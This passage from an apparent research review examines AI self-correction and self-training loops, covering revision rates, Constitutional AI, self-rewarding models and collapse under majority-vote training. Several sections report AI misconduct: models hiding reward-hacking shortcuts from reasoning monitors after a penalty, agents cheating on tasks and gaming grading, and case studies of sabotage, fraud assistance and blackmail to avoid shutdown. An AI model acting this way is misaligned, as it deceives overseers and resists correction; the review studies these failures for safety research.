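Tie and colleagues also measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet repaired and spoiled answers with a method that has the model write and answer its own checking questions. On one set of mathematics problems, Claude repaired 36% of wrong answers and spoiled 8% of right ones. These rates imply a break-even accuracy of 82%, and 81% of Claude's first answers were correct. On questions that require combining several facts, the break-even accuracy was 89% and Claude started at 88%. If the rates hold for Claude's own answers, another round would barely change its accuracy on either test.

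In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) chose tasks on which they expected revision to work. One was a logic puzzle where the goal is to find true and false values that satisfy a long formula, and a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Another was a set of difficult reasoning questions with open-ended answers. The repair and spoiling rates below are calculated from their counts.

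| Model | Puzzles right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Reasoning right at first | Repaired | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35% | 50% | 6% | 17% | 15% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61% | 58% | 1% | 38% | 24% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 74% | 0% | 29% | 14% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79% | 68% | 1% | 35% | 22% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97% | 100% | 0% | 81% | 9% | 0.5% |

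On the puzzles, every model improved greatly and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. On the reasoning questions, most models lost about a quarter of their right answers this way, but their accuracy still rose because they had so many wrong answers to correct. In an extreme case, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers and corrected 12% of its wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. Its accuracy still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. At those rates, further rounds would leave it at about 14%.

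The error-depth hypothesis predicts that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors. This held for Gemini 3 Pro on the open-ended questions, where it was by far the most accurate model and repaired the smallest share. On the puzzles, however, stronger models generally repaired a larger share. A stronger model may well leave deeper errors behind, but this matters less if it can check any answer mechanically.

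The original evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. After one round, DeepSeek had repaired 5 of its 30 errors and GPT-3.5 had repaired 45 of its 168, but the margins of uncertainty for these rates overlap. The gap was much wider than chance could explain only after three rounds. The models also classified their own errors as slips or deeper misunderstandings, and the experiment covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't measure how often revision spoils a correct one.

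Few questions of value have answers that can be checked like those to the puzzles. The task closest to a question of value in Stav and colleagues' experiments was Codenames, a word game in which a player gives a one-word clue and there is no single correct clue. Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored worse as a result. The other four models improved slightly, so the problem was limited to one model. Still, a developer who saw a critic rewrite nearly every draft would have good reason to suspect that it wasn't judging them.

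### Stopping and going back

If a revision makes an answer worse, the system could return to the earlier version. *CyberCorrect* (Wu, Liu and Shu, 2026) describes a loop of this kind built around GPT-4. The loop gives each draft an error score based on three signals: disagreement among five fresh answers, the model's lowest stated confidence in any step, and a check that each step follows from the last. The prompt for the next revision names the suspected type of error and its location. The loop returns to the previous draft if the score rises by more than 0.1, and it stops when the score barely changes or after three rounds.

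On 440 reasoning tasks, most of which contained a planted error, accuracy rose from 58.4% without correction to 79.8% with it. The best competing method reached 73.6%. Removing the error detector lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 3.1 for the stopping rules and 2.7 for the return to earlier drafts. This fits the other evidence that finding errors is the main difficulty.

Wu and colleagues also report that the loop made answers worse in only 8.2% of tasks, compared with 15.6% when it couldn't return to an earlier draft. But they counted an answer as worse when the detector's own score rose, whether or not the answer had really deteriorated. The detector has an obvious weakness. Suppose that the model holds a misconception, so that all five fresh answers agree on the same wrong result, its lowest confidence is 90%, and every step follows from the last. The error score is then

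0.4 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.035

which is far below the 0.3 needed to count as an error. The loop would see little reason to change the answer, and if a later draft happened to be right but less confident, it might go back to the wrong one.

CyberCorrect repaired 78% of arithmetic errors, 65% of gaps in logic and 54% of false premises. A mistaken value is more like a false premise than an arithmetic error, because the reasoning built on it can be flawless. Rules for when to stop revising or go back to an earlier answer can limit the damage from careless editing, but they can't improve the standard the detector uses.

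### Changing the starting error and nothing else

A test for a starting-error threshold would keep the model, prompts and questions the same and change only the amount of error in the first drafts. Most of the experiments above changed something else. Madaan, Tie, Stav and their colleagues compared models, tasks or methods. Kumar and colleagues changed the model through training, Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the feedback, and Wu and colleagues compared loops on the same tasks.

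In the experiment described earlier, Yang and colleagues varied the starting accuracy of a fixed loop and found that it made no difference to the final accuracy. Tyen and colleagues calculated that, with their repair rates for one task, accuracy would rise from 50% to 68.6% but fall from 99% to 92.8%. This calculation can't reveal a threshold because it assumes that the rates don't depend on the starting accuracy. One of the rates was also estimated from only 45 correct answers.

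Huang and colleagues came close to the right design for testing a threshold when they improved the first prompt on the sentence task and kept the correction prompts the same. Correction improved the weaker drafts and made the stronger ones worse, the opposite of what a starting-error threshold would produce. If the score after correction depends linearly on the starting score, the two results imply a break-even starting score of about 69%. But two results aren't enough to tell whether the relationship is linear, and the better prompt may have changed the kind of faults in the drafts as well as their number.

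These experiments were unlikely to reveal a threshold anyway, since a model's errors on other questions can't affect how it revises a given answer. But faults within a single long answer might support one another. A model revising an essay with one false claim may notice that the claim conflicts with the rest. If the essay has ten false claims that all agree, the model may "correct" the one true claim that contradicts them. An experimenter could look for this effect by planting one, three or ten faults in copies of the same draft, then counting the repairs and new errors. *Self-Correction Bench* used a similar method, but varied who appeared to have made the error rather than the number of errors.

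Comparisons between models are a poor substitute, because a stronger model also has different errors left to repair. For example, a weak model might get 40 questions wrong, 30 through slips and 10 through misconceptions, while a strong one gets 12 wrong, with 2 slips and the same 10 misconceptions. If both repair 60% of slips and 5% of misconceptions, the weak model repairs 46% of its errors and the strong one only 14%, even though they are equally good at revision.

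Such comparisons can still show whether a given model is above or below its break-even point on a given task. They can also show whether worse systems are worse critics, as a threshold requires. This pattern appeared on Stav and colleagues' puzzles, where the weakest model repaired the smallest share of its errors and changed more right answers to wrong ones than any other model did. Even so, one round of revision cut that model's share of wrong answers from 65% to 35%.

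## Critique against written principles, in experiments and in production

Most experiments on revising answers used tasks with an answer key. Questions of value have no answer key, so developers give the critic a written standard instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, which aimed to train an assistant to avoid harm without human labels for harmful answers. The only human guidance about harm was two sets of 16 short principles, one for each stage of training, and a few worked examples.

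### From a harmful draft to a trained assistant

The method starts with a model trained only to be helpful, which usually gives harmful answers to harmful requests. Suppose a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi network, and the model's draft recommends an app. The same model then gets a fixed instruction to point out what is harmful in the draft, and it writes that the advice would invade the neighbour's privacy. It then gets another instruction to rewrite the draft without the harmful content, and the new draft advises against the break-in. Bai and colleagues ran four rounds of this for each request, drawing a principle at random each time.

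They used 182,831 requests designed to provoke harmful answers, about three quarters of them written by a model. They then trained a fresh model, which had so far learned only to predict text, on the revisions from all four rounds. They also included ordinary helpful answers that had not been critiqued or revised, to keep the model useful.

In the next stage, Bai and colleagues replaced critiques with comparisons. The newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful request. A feedback model was given both answers and a principle (for example, to prefer what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say), and estimated how likely each answer was to be the better one. The researchers used these estimates, along with human judgements of helpfulness, to train a preference model that scores answers. They then used reinforcement learning to train the assistant towards answers with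 high scores.

The whole procedure runs once. The finished assistant does not write critiques and verdicts for another round, so bad training cannot damage the critic, and a tipping point has no obvious way to arise. The experiment can show whether critique against principles works, but not what would happen if a developer repeated the procedure for ten generations.

### What four rounds of revision changed

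Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with a preference model trained only on human judgments. The harmlessness score and a combined score for harmlessness and helpfulness rose with each of the four revisions, while the score for helpfulness alone fell. When they read the texts, they found that the first revision almost always removed most of the harm, and that the benefit of later ones was harder to see. They also warned that preference models become less reliable at high scores, so the later gains are the least certain. Using more principles did not raise the scores, although they expected it to make the revisions more varied.

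Even the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often wrote inaccurate or overstated critiques, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than its drafts. Bai and colleagues also tried asking for a revision without a critique. Small models did worse this way, but large models did about equally well. So the large models' improvement came mostly from the instruction to remove harmful content, rather than from critiquing the draft.

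Poor critiques probably did little damage because nearly every draft in this experiment deserved criticism. Suppose that a revision repairs 70% of harmful answers and spoils 20% of good ones by making them evasive or preachy. If 90% of the drafts are harmful, one round reduces the share of bad answers to 29%. On everyday requests, where perhaps 2% of the drafts are harmful, the same round would raise it to 20%. Bai and colleagues avoided this by leaving the ordinary answers unrevised. A developer who tested a critic only on provocative requests and then applied it to everything could make a good assistant much worse.

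This loop improved a model that initially gave harmful answers to a very large share of such requests, which is evidence against a starting-error threshold defined by the share of bad outputs. But the drafts were harmful because earlier training had rewarded only helpfulness. The model had still learned from its training text what people regard as harmful, and the instructions relied on that knowledge. The experiment did not test a model whose idea of harm was itself wrong, in which case the instructions would have relied on that wrong idea.

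### Better judges and overtrained assistants

Bai and colleagues gave models of several sizes 438 pairs of answers and asked which was more helpful, honest or harmless. Larger models chose more accurately, and their accuracy rose further when they reasoned in writing first. The trend suggested that models with somewhat more than 52 billion parameters would match preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Some of the models had received no training in harmlessness, so recognising what people consider harmful seems to depend more on general ability than on how well a model behaves.

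Crowdworkers judged the finished assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels for harm. Part of its lead may come from a change in the crowdworkers' instructions. For this comparison, Bai and colleagues told them that if two answers were equally harmless, they should prefer one that explained its objections over one that merely refused. The other assistant was trained on labels collected earlier, when the instructions had probably favoured refusals, so it was judged by a different standard from the one it was trained on.

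Training for too long made the constitutional assistant worse. It became overly harsh towards people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. The preference model apparently gave such phrases high scores, so the assistant learned to use them whether or not they suited the conversation. This resembles the result in the theorems on retraining, where a model converges on the judgements of a biased verifier.

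Several changes helped. Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage overreaction and drew on all 16 principles when they collected verdicts. They also limited the feedback model's confidence. When it reasoned in writing first, it usually committed itself almost completely to one answer, so they forced its probabilities into the range from 40% to 60%. A typical preference model learns to separate two answers by a score of

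ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the probability that the first is better. A verdict of 99% calls for a gap of 4.6 and a verdict of 60% for a gap of 0.4. The limit therefore preserves the direction of each verdict but makes the reward for extreme answers much smaller. It does nothing about a verdict that points the wrong way.

### A small model that could not stop

*Constitution or Collapse?* (Xue Zhang, 2025) repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, a model less than a sixth the size of Anthropic's largest. Llama answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against Anthropic's published principles and revised the answers. Zhang trained it on about 10,000 of the revised conversations, then on 5,000 pairs of its own answers, in which GPT-4o, a far stronger model, had chosen the better one. The table compares the resulting model with a version of Llama trained only to follow instructions.

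| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that produced a harmful answer | 71% | 42% |
| Conversation score, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Conversation score, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Conversation score, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

The attacks succeeded about 41% less often, a fall of 29 percentage points. Average helpfulness dropped by about 10%, mostly in the second turn of the conversations. The final model also showed signs of what Zhang calls collapse. It ended some answers by repeating polite closing sentences again and again, inviting further questions and wishing the user a great day.

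Zhang concluded that self-improvement may be an emergent property, which small models lack because their output is not good enough to learn from. If so, a model needs some minimum starting quality to improve itself. But Zhang traced the repetition to strings of repeated emojis in many of Llama's revisions, which the trained model imitated by repeating whole sentences. The principles concerned harm and offence, so they gave no grounds for criticising the repeated emojis.

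A small change in a model's behavior can cause this kind of failure. If each closing sentence leads to another with probability *r*, the average number of closing sentences is 1/(1 − *r*), which is 2 when *r* is 50%, 10 when it is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. One bad pattern can therefore make a model look broken even when its judgment about harm is as good as before. Llama became much harder to attack, so its output was good enough to train it to resist attacks.

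The contrast with Anthropic's model is weak evidence about the effect of model size for other reasons too. Zhang used far fewer requests than Bai and colleagues, one revision per answer instead of four, and a different method for training on the verdicts. Zhang also trained on the revised conversations without mixing in ordinary helpful answers, which may explain some of the lost helpfulness. Because GPT-4o supplied the verdicts, the experiment only partly tested self-critique.

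Four training runs would distinguish between the explanations. A small model and a large one would each be trained once on Llama's raw revisions and once on the same revisions with the emojis removed. If both models repeat themselves after training on the raw text and neither does after the clean text, the text is the cause. If only the small model repeats itself after the raw text, size gives some protection against bad examples, as Zhang suspects. If the small model repeats itself even after the clean text, a minimum starting quality becomes the better explanation. On present evidence, faulty training text is the simplest explanation.

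### One instruction, repeated

A still simpler method uses neither critiques nor further training. The user adds a general instruction, such as a request to avoid stereotypes, and the model answers again. In *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) found in three experiments that the ability to self-correct in this way appears at about 22 billion parameters and usually grows with model size and with training on human feedback. They thought a model must be able to follow instructions and have learned concepts such as discrimination to do this.

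*Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction* (2024) found the ability in a model with 3.8 billion parameters after good safety training, so that apparent minimum size did not hold. The boundary depends on how developers train a model, which makes parameter count at best a rough substitute for whatever makes self-correction possible.

Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a user repeats such an instruction, in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They used a 7-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4 for tasks involving images. On all six tasks, the answers improved at first and then changed little. Multiple-choice answers about social bias settled after one round, while continuing a text without toxic language took about six rounds to settle.

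They also trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments and used it to find a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity. Over the rounds, the activity moved away from toxicity and then settled. The model's uncertainty also fell, so that when it wrote several answers, they differed less in meaning. An earlier version, *On the Intrinsic Self-Correction Capability of LLMs* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2024), reports that the model's confidence also came to match its accuracy more closely. The proposed explanation is that the repeated instruction keeps activating the same moral concept, which narrows the range of answers until little is left to change.

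The most informative test used immoral instructions. When the model received them in every round, its internal activity also settled, but in a more toxic state than with no instruction. Where it settled therefore depended on the instruction. When the experimenters inserted immoral instructions only in rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activity became much more toxic at once, despite the earlier moral instructions. Liu and colleagues call the activated concepts irreversible, but this result suggests that a single contrary sentence can reverse them.

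A developer who sees a stable state can therefore conclude that further rounds would waste money. But a malicious instruction also produces a stable state, so assessing the values requires a separate measure, such as human ratings of toxicity.

### Revising well and judging badly

Even the separate measures can be narrow. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2024) tested models on questions that could lead them to apply a stereotype to people in a short story. The table shows some results for Mistral-7B after the last round. In the last column, another model commented on each answer without giving an answer of its own.

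| Topic | No correction | General instruction | Instruction and written reasoning | Comments from another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 58.6% | 87.0% | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Disability | 69.4% | 88.1% | 97.6% | 98.7% |
| Gender identity | 78.9% | 91.8% | 99.4% | 98.6% |
| Religion | 89.6% | 95.7% | 94.9% | 97.3% |

These gains are large, but the researchers used only questions where the right answer is that the story doesn't give enough information to tell. A model could score 100% by never naming anyone, even when a story makes the answer clear. The test can measure how many stereotyped answers a round corrects, but it can hardly detect when a round makes the model too cautious.

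The researchers tested judgment separately from revision to find out whether the models understood their own improvements. In the toxicity task, they took two responses at random from the same series of revisions and asked the model which was less toxic. The models picked the less toxic response less often than revision had reduced toxicity. In the stereotype task, the researchers asked which social group the stereotype concerned. Mistral answered less accurately after self-correction than without it on four of the six topics examined. The researchers concluded that models can correct their responses while remaining largely insensitive to the moral difference between those responses.

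This conclusion is plausible, but the tests are harder than they seem. If a series contains five responses and nearly all the improvement comes in the first revision, only four of the ten possible pairs include the original. The other six compare responses that are almost equally toxic. A model that ranked those four pairs correctly and guessed on the rest would score 70%, even if revision had improved every series. In the stereotype test, a model that has just been given several instructions to avoid stereotypes may also avoid naming the stereotyped group, even if it could otherwise answer correctly.

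Bai and colleagues' results support the same conclusion, however, because the revisions were also better than the inaccurate critiques behind them. This gap does limited harm in a loop that only revises answers, because a model can follow an instruction to write something milder without knowing exactly what was wrong. The main disadvantage of such a loop is that it cannot tell when to stop.

Training on verdicts is more vulnerable to the critic's errors. In the second stage of constitutional AI, the feedback model chooses between two answers, which is almost the task that Liu, Qi and their colleagues set. If it can recognise blatant harm but only guesses between two mild answers, its verdicts become less informative as the assistant improves. Suppose it is right about 90% of pairs with a clear difference and 50% of the rest. When clear differences make up 80% of the pairs, it is right 82%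 of the time. If the assistant's improvement reduces that share to 10%, it is right 54% of the time, and a small consistent preference, perhaps for stock reassurance, can outweigh the remaining signal. Progress would slow and then turn into drift, even though the critic had not changed.

### Principles and graders in use

Developers have since written longer principles and used them for more purposes. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In December 2024 it described a training method called deliberative alignment, in which a model learns the text of safety rules and reasons about them before it answers. A grading model with access to the rules then scores the answers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that states values and explains the reasons for them. Anthropic says that Claude uses this document to write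 training conversations and rank possible responses, and that the company can train later versions of Claude on the results.

This turns constitutional AI into a successor loop, but every generation can reread the same fixed text, which helps keep misreadings from building up. The protection is incomplete because a model's reading of a word like "honest" depends on its training, part of which came from an earlier model's reading. The interpretation can therefore drift while the wording stays the same. The obvious way to notice this drift is to have people test the finished models.

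Developers and outside groups now publish such tests, and some of the results are encouraging. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an independent record of safety tests, lists how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. In November 2026, the rate for Google's Gemini 4 Neon was 8.0%.

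That figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so it could mean that the model cheats occasionally in all of them, or that it cheats every time in two and never in the other 23. Self-critique would have much more trouble removing the second pattern, since the model's critiques would presumably not flag the cheating in those two scenarios. Likewise, the average could fall across successive models while a few faults never improve.

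*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes new kinds of failure, with case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material or coached whistleblowers. A year earlier, the same line of research had reported models that blackmailed a user in an experimental scenario to avoid a shutdown. Case studies do not give rates, so they are compatible with a real decline in cheating. But they show that improvement on one published measure is weak evidence about behaviour that the measure leaves out.

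A decline also does not establish that self-critique caused it, because developers change the training data, tasks, graders and principles between models and repair the loopholes that earlier models exploited. Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. To isolate the effect of critique, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the critic and one without, and publish both results.

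### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Google has published a comparison close to this, involving a misapplied penalty. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

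Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that did not contribute to any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, which would have looked like great progress to anyone who judged the model by its reasoning. But features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the beginning to 36.4% by the end.

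The percentages are easier to compare as counts. Suppose the model initially took 1,000 shortcuts on a set of tasks, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features reflects an equal rise in shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Not mentioned | 112 | 459 |

On these assumptions, silent shortcuts became four times as common, while shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%. The model's use of hacking terms fell much more sharply, perhaps because it still mentioned most shortcuts but wrote less about each. If so, a monitor that counts those terms would show a far larger improvement than one that checks whether each shortcut is mentioned at all. Neither would show that shortcuts overall had become more common.

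Google also examined a comparable run after it had removed the model's reasoning from view, and in that run the model kept mentioning hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, but the comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it isn't evidence that the penalty made the model take more of them. Shortcuts often become more common in training simply because they earn rewards. The size of the effect may also differ between models. Cheng points out that Gemini models have been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when told to, and such a model might leave things out more easily.

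The rule behind the penalty was sound, since developers do want models to avoid shortcuts, but applying it to the model's reasoning caused a problem. A model can escape such a penalty either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second is often easier. Each training step then makes the remaining faults harder to see, so the critic's error rate rises even if the critic stays the same. A critic that applied a written principle to a model's private reasoning would create the same incentive, however good the principle was. Its error rate would rise even from a low starting point, because the model learns to hide whatever shortcuts it still takes.

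Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. They also report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. OpenAI had taken a similar precaution in deliberative alignment by giving the reinforcement learning grader the answer but not the reasoning behind it. Faults are often easiest to find in the reasoning, but developers can keep it informative only if they do not train the model on what they find there.

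## Experiments in which models train on their own judgments

Constitutional AI trains an assistant on a model's judgments only once, so the critic is never trained on the results. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) had the newly trained model score the next batch of answers. Chen and colleagues describe this as the first widely noted training loop to be truly recursive.

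Yuan and colleagues took a Llama 2 70B model that had learned from human examples how to answer requests and grade answers, then trained it for two rounds on its own scores. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a version of GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. Its agreement with human rankings of answers rose slightly, from 79% to 82%. A nearly aligned system would need to improve at both answering and judging to move closer to its intended values. However, the model's answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers when judging. Two rounds are also too few to show what many more would do.

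### Majority vote as a reward

Majority-vote training, which rewards the answers that match a model's most common one, is easier to analyse. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question three times, and each answer is right with probability *p*. A right answer earns a reward unless both of the others are wrong, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − *p*)². A wrong answer earns a reward unless both of the others are right, so its chance is 1 − *p*².

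Training acts on the log-odds of the right answer, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A rewarded right answer raises them in proportion to 1 − *p*, and a rewarded wrong answer lowers them in proportion to *p*, because a surprising answer causes a larger adjustment. The average movement, or drift, is therefore

*p*(1 − *p*)[1 − (1 − *p*)²] − (1 − *p*)*p*[1 − *p*²] = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

The drift is +0.084 at *p* = 70% and −0.084 at 30%. It is zero at 50%, and training moves *p* further from 50% on either side. Each yes-or-no question therefore has a starting-error threshold of 50%. In the noisy-judge theorem's terms, *J* = 2*p* − 1, so the vote judges better than chance only on questions the model already answers correctly more than half the time.

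### Accuracy that rises and then falls

With more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) analyses majority-vote training with a penalty of strength *β* for departing from the previous model. If each round ran to convergence, it would multiply the odds of the leading answer by e^(1/*β*). With *β* = 1, a leading answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and 93% over three rounds. Real training takes only a small step in each round, so the share rises more slowly.

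They proved that the leading answer's probability approaches 100% if that answer never loses its lead and gains probability in every round. The result depends heavily on these assumptions, so it matters whether they hold in practice. He and colleagues trained a model on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 answers per round. The leading answers started with only 7% to 15% of the votes and had at least 98.5% after 50 rounds, and none lost its lead. A loop can therefore start with an error rate above 90% and finish near zero if the leading answer is right.

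A model that trains on its own judgments rarely changes its preferred answer. In a further experiment, the model trained on each of 25 problems separately, with a reward based on confidence instead of a majority vote. Training turned two wrong answers into right ones and one right answer into a wrong one. In the other 22 cases, it only made the model more certain of its initial preference.

Results at first looked much better on a large training set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. Early in training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base did as well or better on three contests when trained with majority voting than when trained with the true answers. Then its accuracy fell while its reward for agreeing with itself kept rising. The researchers tuned four training settings for each of five kinds of self-generated reward, and nearly every combination eventually failed. The most stable one lasted about 1,000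 updates. A model rewarded for the total probability of its answers wrote ever shorter ones, because each additional word lowers that probability. Models trained to reduce their uncertainty began to repeat themselves.

Starting with a better model delays collapse and may sometimes prevent it, although the models compared differ in much more than their starting error. A version of Qwen that had learned from a strong reasoning model's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards accurate throughout the run, while a related base model's reward accuracy fell almost to zero within 200 updates. Across seven models, the ones that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with true answers.

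Training can collapse even without bad verdicts. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Lin in which a code model's accuracy rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, even though real tests supplied the rewards. A developer therefore needs a comparison run with true labels before blaming self-judgment. The study by He and colleagues included one, and it did not show the same decline.

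### More problems, less stability

Whether training stayed stable depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained the same model on between 32 and 16,384 problems, with 600 updates each time. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the model's reward rose while its accuracy fell. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds. Training never collapsed with 32 problems and always collapsed with 512. Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

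In one run, the model trained on 32 problems for which its majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of its majority answers to these problems were correct, yet its scores on two mathematics contests had improved. It may have learned something useful for other problems, such as how to present a final answer. A loop can therefore make a model worse on the questions it trains on and better on others, so a developer who measured only one of these would misjudge the loop's effect.

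He and colleagues suggest that a model memorises a small set without changing its general behaviour. After 600 updates, training on 32 problems had moved the model's answers away from the original model's by less than training on 512 problems had, but only by a factor of about two. Memorisation of small sets doesn't explain why the larger sets made accuracy fall. Suppose the right answer leads on 600 of 1,000 problems. If the model simply moved to the leading answer on each problem, accuracy would settle at 60%.

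### Why many problems collapse together

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, traces the fall to parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) that all the problems share. Some parameters affect one kind of problem, while others affect nearly everything the model writes, for example by biasing it towards short answers or towards "yes".

Suppose a model favours yes on half of the problems and no on the other half, giving its preferred answer a probability of 62% in each case. By chance, an early update shifts all of the probabilities slightly towards yes, so the probability of the preferred answer rises to about 65% in the first group and falls to about 60% in the second. According to the drift formula, the pull towards yes in the first group is now 0.067, while the pull towards no in the second is only 0.047. The shared bias therefore grows, and it can eventually turn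 every answer into a yes.

This happens only while the model is undecided. The drift is strongest at 79% certainty, where it reaches 0.096. Beyond that point, a problem contributes less to the drift as the model becomes more certain of its answer, so a small shared bias shrinks again. Training also makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, and the outcome depends on whether that certainty passes 79% before the shared bias overrides the individual answers. With *N* problems, each receives only 1/*N* of the training, but the shared parameters learn from all of it. A larger training set therefore keeps the model undecided for longer and gives the bias more time to grow.

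While the problems move from their starting confidence to 79%, the shared bias grows by a factor whose natural logarithm is

*λ*² × *N* × ln(0.096 / *F*)

where *F* is the drift at the starting confidence and *λ* measures how strongly the shared parameters affect each problem. If the initial random bias has size *δ*, collapse requires growth by a factor of roughly 1/*δ*. The critical number of problems is therefore about

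*N* = ln(1/*δ*) / [*λ*² × ln(0.096 / *F*)]

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when the logarithm reached about 2.6, or roughly 14-fold growth. With *λ* = 0.1 and a starting confidence of 62%, *F* is 0.058 and the formula gives a critical number of about 510. The simulations gave 536. The number fell to 189 when the model started at 54% and rose to 8,740 when it started at 75%. When it started at 80% or more, the model's answer did not change on any problem, even with 16,384 problems and longer training. Collapse depended mainly on the size of the whole training set, since using 16 times as many problems in each update only about doubled the critical number.

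In these simulations, the leading answer was right on 80% of the problems. Accuracy stayed close to 80% below the critical number of problems and fell to 50% above it. Many problems started on the safe side of their own 50% threshold but crossed it because of what the model learned from other problems. The starting error that a loop can tolerate therefore depends on how many problems the model trains on, how confident it is about them, and how much the problems have in common.

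Ding then tested the explanation on a small transformer that had to decide whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. For one ordinary network, no run collapsed with 16 training problems, and all six did with 512. A modified network read each input twice, the second time with its halves swapped, and used the difference between the two results. This cancels any general bias towards one answer, and none of the network's 168 runs collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that shared parameters cause the collapse, because the two sets of runs differed only in that bias.

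The formula was much less successful at predicting when a given network would collapse. The best predictor, which used measurements from before training, was right in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. One ordinary network that should have been almost completely stable collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. In some of the modified networks, training changed how strongly problems affected one another, which accounts for part of the error. This changed much less in the ordinary networks, so their unexpected collapses need another explanation. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so it is still unknown whether the same mechanism explains the boundary between 128 and 512 problems.

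To stop the network from giving the same answer to every problem, Ding gave it a bonus for balancing its yes and no answers across problems. The network stopped doing so, but its accuracy still fell to chance because its answers came to follow an arbitrary rule that happened to produce as many yeses as noes. When a model trains on value judgments, the shared bias might be a general tendency to refuse or to reassure. A developer who checked only that the model still refused some requests and granted others could miss this kind of collapse.

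### Judging that is easier than answering

Self-judgment can also work on a large training set. He et al. used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions take search to find but only simple arithmetic to check. The model wrote a solution and then, when prompted separately, judged whether it was correct. It trained on 4,000 puzzles, far more than the 512 that led to collapse under majority voting. At around 200 updates, its judgments became less accurate as it found wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the model's true score continued to rise.

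The method worked more reliably in a model that was better at following instructions. A version trained to follow instructions improved from just over 60% to more than 80% with either of two wordings of the checking prompt, while the base version improved with only one. A majority vote only shows which answer the model already prefers, whereas a separate check can reject an answer that the model gives every time. For values, the comparable case is blatant harm, which models often recognise in their own output.

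### Code models that review their own code

Checking a whole program is harder than checking a sum. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, Song, Cai and Zhao (2026) retrained four code models on their own programs for five rounds. In each round, a model wrote programs, 5,000 of them were selected through some form of review, and the model learned to imitate the selected programs.

The researchers compared five forms of review. One accepted everything. Two used fixed outside rules: one accepted programs that compiled, and the other accepted programs that were long enough and not too repetitive. In the last two, the model reviewed its own programs and kept either the quarter that were most predictable to it or the quarter that it rated most clearly as "good" rather than "bad".

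The table shows the share of problems solved on HumanEval+, a set of short programming tasks with thorough tests. It includes only the best-performing version of the outside rules and of self-review.

| Model | Start | No review | Outside rule | Self-review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder, 1.1 billion parameters | 17.1% | 7.3% | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 27.4% | 10.4% | 9.2% | 12.2% |
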